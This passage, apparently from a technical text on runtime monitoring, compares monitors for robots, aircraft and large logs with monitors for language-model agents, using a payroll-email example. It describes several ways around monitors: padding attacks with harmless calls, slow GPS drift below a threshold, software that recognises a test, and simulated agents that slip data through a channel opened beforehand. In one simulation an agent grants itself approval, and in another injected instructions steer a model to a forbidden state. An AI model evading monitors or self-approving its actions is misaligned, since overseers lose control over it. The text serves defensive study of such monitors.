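Kempa and colleagues wanted a monitor that could identify the faulty sensor, so that the robot could recover by itself. Each knee had two position sensors and a separate motor encoder. The first rule was based on the engineers' description of the fault in ordinary language. If the two position sensors differed by more than one radian, the rule classified the one that disagreed with the encoder as faulty.

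A Robonaut2 on Earth then developed the fault, which gave the team a real recording. In it, the encoder jumped to 998 radians, an impossible position, so comparing the sensors with it was useless. The team had assumed the encoder would keep its value during a fault.

The revised rule attributes the fault to whichever sensor's reading jumps at the moment the encoder goes out of range. To detect a jump, the monitor divides the joint's range into six regions and checks whether the reading has moved from one region to another. The rule grew from 17 instructions to 154, or 100 after the compiler merged repeated parts. When Kempa and colleagues replayed the recorded traces through real hardware, the monitor caught the fault and raised no false alarms in normal operation. This is encouraging, but the recordings covered only a few incidents.

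The experts understood the robot well but still described the fault wrongly. The rules for deferred harm are based on weaker evidence, because nearly all the attack traces come from simulated tools and invented users. The first recording of a real attack may show that an assumption in the linked payroll rule is also wrong.

Writing the rules also takes a lot of work. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018) spent about a year adding monitors to unmanned aircraft at the German Aerospace Center, as they describe in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*. They interviewed the engineer responsible for each component and tested the rules on old flight logs. They call this work "extremely difficult and expensive", but also report large benefits for debugging and documentation.

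### Stable rules and changing software

Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft, worked with researchers on monitors for three years. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the monitors' rules stayed the same while the software around them kept changing. Log files, simulators and test flights each supplied data in a different format, and the company often changed its hardware.

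In one system, a translation layer sits between the aircraft and the monitor. At start-up, this layer checks that the incoming data contains every input the rules need. If an input is missing, the monitor reports an error before the flight instead of failing during it. In a test flight of a cargo drone, the monitor sent its reports to the remote pilot's ground station.

An agent's monitor needs the same start-up check. Suppose an update renames the email tool from "send_email" to "dispatch_message". A monitor that looks for the old name would miss every later send and report no violations. With the check, the software would not run the agent until someone had classified the new tool.

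The Volocopter monitors can also evaluate a rule at fixed times, even if no event arrives. One of them reports a violation if a remote-control computer loses its main connection and doesn't switch to the backup within 200 milliseconds. A monitor for agents could use the same method to detect on Friday that the agent had missed its deadline for reporting the payroll task.

### Errors inside the monitor

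Copilot monitors have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. They gave advance warning of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The rule for that switch, like the triggering rule for payroll, requires a condition to hold before the action.

Copilot translates each rule into a C program, and the translation can contain errors. Scott and colleagues built a tool that tries to prove, for each monitor, that the C program gives the same outputs as the original rule. While testing it on Copilot's own examples, they found several bugs in Copilot. Some caused unsafe memory use. Another made the C version of the sign function return 1 instead of 0 for an input of 0. The Copilot developers have since fixed the bugs.

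The proof still depends on the C compiler and assumes that the code responding to an alarm doesn't overwrite the monitor's memory. It also can't show that the rule itself is right.

In agent monitors, the formula is probably less error-prone than the code that turns tool calls into logical events. In the replay study, three independent tools agreed on the recorded attacks, while mistakes in classifying tool calls changed the detection rate by several percentage points. A developer with limited time should therefore test that code before trying to prove the monitor correct.

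### Large logs

MonPoly has had several large trials, including one in a Nokia research project where about 180 people in Switzerland let their phones upload personal data to a set of databases. The policies restricted who could use the data and required a deletion in one database to reach the others within a time limit. Engineers caused some of the violations by testing and debugging the live system. A payroll monitor could likewise report violations caused by a developer trying out the agent on real files.

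A 2014 study used MonPoly to check 400 gigabytes of relevant log data from about 35,000 computers at Google. One copy of the program could not process that much data, so the researchers split the log into slices and checked them in parallel. They proved that checking the slices finds the same violations as checking the whole log. The linked payroll rule is easy to split because it never compares one address with another, so each slice can cover a different group of addresses. A limit on the total number of confidential emails would be harder to split, because every email counts towards it.

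The Internet Computer, a network that runs financial and other applications, has more than 1,200 machines and produces over 400 gigabytes of logs a day. In *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, Basin, Dietiker and colleagues wrote eight rules for it. One reports a delay if more than 80 seconds pass between two consecutive blocks of transactions, unless the group of machines producing them is changing its membership. The rule reports the delay only when the later block arrives, so it would never report a group that had permanently stopped producing blocks.

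The existing logs usually lacked information the rules needed, so the network's engineers had to add it. They judged some additions infeasible, and the team dropped the rules that depended on them. Four of the eight final rules need detailed log entries that the live system omits to save capacity. MonPoly could check two of the other four in real time but fell behind on the remaining two.

When a preliminary rule fired, the team sorted the violation into one of three groups:

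- a real bug in the network
- a rule based on a misunderstanding of the network
- a mistake in the formula

The team found more kinds of real bugs while developing the rules than while running the final versions. Writing a precise rule forced them to find out how the system worked. A company might benefit in the same way from deciding exactly what counts as approval for a payroll email, even before it installs a monitor.

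Basin and colleagues also dealt with events from before the monitor started by querying the network's registry and putting its current membership at the start of the log. A developer who adds a monitor to an agent already in use could similarly list every saved task and treat each address in those tasks as unconfirmed until the user reviews it.

### Java rules and real bugs

Fixed, well-documented interfaces don't prevent false alarms. In 2016, Owolabi Legunsen and colleagues tested 199 published rules about how programs should use Java's standard library. Experts had written 182 of them, and software tools had inferred the other 17 from existing code. The researchers monitored 200 open-source projects for violations while running the projects' tests, then inspected a large sample of the violations.

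| Source of the rules | Violations inspected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 652 | 82.8% |
| Inferred by programs | 200 | 97.9% |

The researchers reported 95 bugs to developers, who had fixed 74 by the time the study appeared. The rules were useful, but an engineer had to read several harmless violations for each real problem.

A typical Java rule requires a program to check that a list has another item before fetching one. A program that has already checked the list's length can safely skip this step, but the monitor still reports a violation because the rule allows only one safe way to write the program. Similarly, a rule that accepts only one form of approval for a payroll email would flag an email that the user approved in another form.

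These percentages are shares of alarms, so they can't be compared with the benign firing rates measured for agents, which are shares of harmless runs. They do show that a rule can come from an expert and be correct as a formula, yet still mostly flag harmless behaviour. False alarms have been a problem in vehicle monitoring too. According to Kempa and colleagues, a monitor called EgMon found safety violations in recorded data from an autonomous research vehicle, but its false-alarm rate would have been unacceptable on Robonaut2.

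### Attackers who know the detector

Unlike a broken sensor, an intruder tries to avoid detection. In 2001, Muriel Roger and Jean Goubault-Larrecq proposed using temporal logic to find attacks in computer logs. Three years later, Prasad Naldurg, Koushik Sen and Prasanna Thati built Monid, which used the EAGLE logic to describe attack patterns. Its rules could connect data values across events and count them, and it detected several kinds of attack in test logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

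These patterns describe known attacks, so an attacker who knows a pattern can look for a sequence of steps that has the same effect but doesn't match it. Detectors that learn normal behaviour have a similar weakness. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto studied a detector that flagged unusual short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They padded an attack with harmless calls until every short sequence looked normal.

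Padding would not defeat the linked payroll rule, but the attacker can target the information the rule relies on. For example, the outsider could pose as the accountant and persuade the user to confirm *r*.

Aviation has a comparable problem with ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions, because anyone with a suitable transmitter can send false ones. Baumeister and colleagues describe an aviation standard that therefore requires a second sensor, usually one that actively probes the surrounding airspace. Their monitor checks the broadcasts against the second sensor instead of averaging the two, since a false position would still distort the average.

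Adolf and colleagues use physics for a similar check. Their monitor uses the aircraft's speed to calculate how far it could have travelled between readings, and reports a GPS fault if the GPS position has moved over a metre further than that. At 10 metres per second and 50 readings per second, the aircraft travels 20 centimetres between readings, so a sudden shift of five metres is clearly false. But the check compares only neighbouring readings, so an attacker who could shift the position by half a metre at each reading would move it by 25 metres in a second while staying below the threshold.

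The staff directory could serve as the payroll agent's second source, but only if it lists the accountant and its owner doesn't update it from the same emails.

### Software that recognises a test

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars is the best-known example of software that met its requirements only under inspection. It recognised when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and turned on the full emission controls. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on roads with portable measuring equipment.

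The researchers found the problem because they measured the cars in ordinary use, with instruments the manufacturer didn't control. Repeating the official test would never have revealed it. This is a strong argument for monitoring an agent after release, and for running the monitor outside the agent.

Pedro D'Argenio and colleagues later gave a formal definition of software that doesn't cheat in this way. For emissions, it says roughly that a small change to the driving test may cause only a small change in the exhaust:

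```
if   distance(standard drive, other drive) ≤ a
then distance(standard emissions, other emissions) ≤ b
```

The rule compares two runs, so it is a hyperproperty, and a tester can look for violations by driving variations of the standard test. Someone has to choose the limits *a* and *b* in advance. If *a* is too small, the rule excludes the drives that would expose the cheating, and if it is too large, the rule includes drives in which a car without cheating software would also pollute more.

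Choosing these limits is much harder for an agent. The difference between two speeds is easy to measure, but "send the file" and "don't send the file" differ by one word and require opposite actions. A tester could instead change only details that should not matter, for example by having the software rehearse the payroll task several times with different dates, file names and simulated inboxes. If the agent sends the file to *r* in only some rehearsals, someone should investigate, although random variation in the model could also explain the difference.

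### Monitored agents in a simulated world

Simulation lets researchers test a gate on agents without risking real harm. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that plan medical evacuations and military supply convoys, and another that handles personal data. The gate tries each tool call on a copy of the simulated world, checks the result, and then carries out the call or discards it.

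The gate combines a temporal logic monitor, a monitor that tracks where people and data are, and a monitor that searches free text for certain words. In one example, an aircraft receives a protective medical marking, plans a route across the front line, and adds ammunition to its cargo under an innocent heading. Each step is acceptable by itself, but the aircraft must not cross the line with both the marking and the ammunition. The temporal monitor records the marking, the text monitor finds the ammunition, and the location monitor detects when the aircraft is about to cross.

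Kekatos and colleagues measured the gate's effect using a fixed planning program that tried to send a casualty's medical record to the fastest facility and contained no rules about sharing records.

| Result over 400 simulated missions | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a forbidden state | 77.0% | 0% |
| Delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |

The gate refused at least one call in 308 missions. In 248 of these, the program found a permitted way to deliver the record, usually after two extra tool calls. In the other 60, no permitted facility was reachable, so the mission had to fail. The program recovered well partly because each refusal came with advice either to change the destination or to obtain an approval, which the program always followed.

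A smaller test used a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 12 missions in each condition. With injected instructions, the model reached the forbidden state in six missions without the gate and in none with it. But the gate also refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission when there was no attack. The test is weak evidence about current agents because it used few missions and a very small model.

The most useful results came from attempts to get around the gate. The location rule covered the tools for moving a record, but three other tools could create, copy or summarise a record in a forbidden place without triggering the rule. One attack had the structure of a deferred harmful action. The agent opened a data channel to a forbidden location while no protected record existed, which broke no rule, and then created the record, which could leave through the open channel.

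Kekatos and colleagues fixed the gap and added an automatic test of every tool that can place a record. The payroll agent would need a similar test for every way to get a file out, because a rule about email alone would miss shared links, calendar attachments and uploads.

The agent could also grant itself permission, because it had access to the tools for issuing approvals. It approved a release and then carried it out, and the temporal monitor accepted the approval. In the repaired version, the monitor records who issued each approval and ignores those from the agent. The payroll rule has the same weakness if the agent can call the tool that records `confirmed(r)`.

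In another error, two parts of the program looked up the same approval under different names, which made the gate too strict. The handwritten attack contained no approval, so the gate blocked it and seemed to work. When the team generated harmless missions that contained the approval, the gate refused all 33. Testing only attacks would not have revealed the error.

The zero violation rates come from scenarios that the developers designed around their own rules. The simulation also gives the gate an advantage it wouldn't have with real agents, because the program has access to the full state of its world and can undo any step. A payroll monitor, for example, can't test an email on a copy of the recipient's inbox and then undo it.

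### Which conditions hold for agents

The successful monitors for aircraft and other machines relied on five conditions, which hold only partly for agents.

| Condition | Aircraft, vehicles and conventional software | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interfaces | Each signal or function has a documented format, though formats change during development. | Tool calls have a fixed format, but users add tools, and several tools can have the same effect. |
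| Known physics | Speed and force limit what can happen in the next few seconds. | No comparable law limits the agent's next call. |
| Stable requirements | Regulations and design limits change slowly. | Company policies can be stable, but permission often depends on the user's latest request. |
| Trusted sensors | Most errors are faults, and a second sensor can reveal them. | The software can record its own tool calls reliably, but outsiders write much of the text that the agent reads. |
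| No adaptation to the monitor | An engine doesn't look for another way to overheat after a shutdown. | Attackers can study the rules, and an agent may try another tool after a refusal. |

Fixed interfaces are the easiest condition to restore. A developer can limit the agent to a short list of tools, send all outgoing files through one of them and stop the agent from installing more. Requirements can also be kept stable for routine office work, where a policy's list of permitted recipients for payroll files might stay the same all year.

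Trust in the monitor's inputs is harder to restore, but the monitor can limit its reliance on outside text. It can get records of tool calls from the software, approvals from a button only the user can press, and addresses from a protected directory. It still needs another program to interpret the emails.

Aircraft monitors can warn early because they can use physics to calculate where the aircraft will be. An agent's actions can't be calculated this way, so its developer can only restrict which actions are possible, for example by letting a scheduled task send files only to recipients the user approved when creating it. The monitor then doesn't have to predict what the agent will do on Monday, because the email tool would reject *r*.

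Adaptation matters more the longer an attacker can experiment. An attacker who can install their own copy of the agent can test thousands of versions of an email against the same rules before sending one, while an outsider who sends a single email and never learns the result has little chance to adjust it. Developers of intrusion detectors have faced this problem for decades and regularly update their rules in response, so those rules are less stable than the ones for an aircraft.

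Aircraft engineers create many of these conditions by keeping interfaces fixed, adding independent sensors and limiting what each component can do. A payroll agent with three tools and an approved list of recipients could come fairly close to meeting them. A personal assistant that reads any web page, writes its own scripts and adds new skills every week could not, and its users would probably reject the restrictions that would make it easier to monitor.
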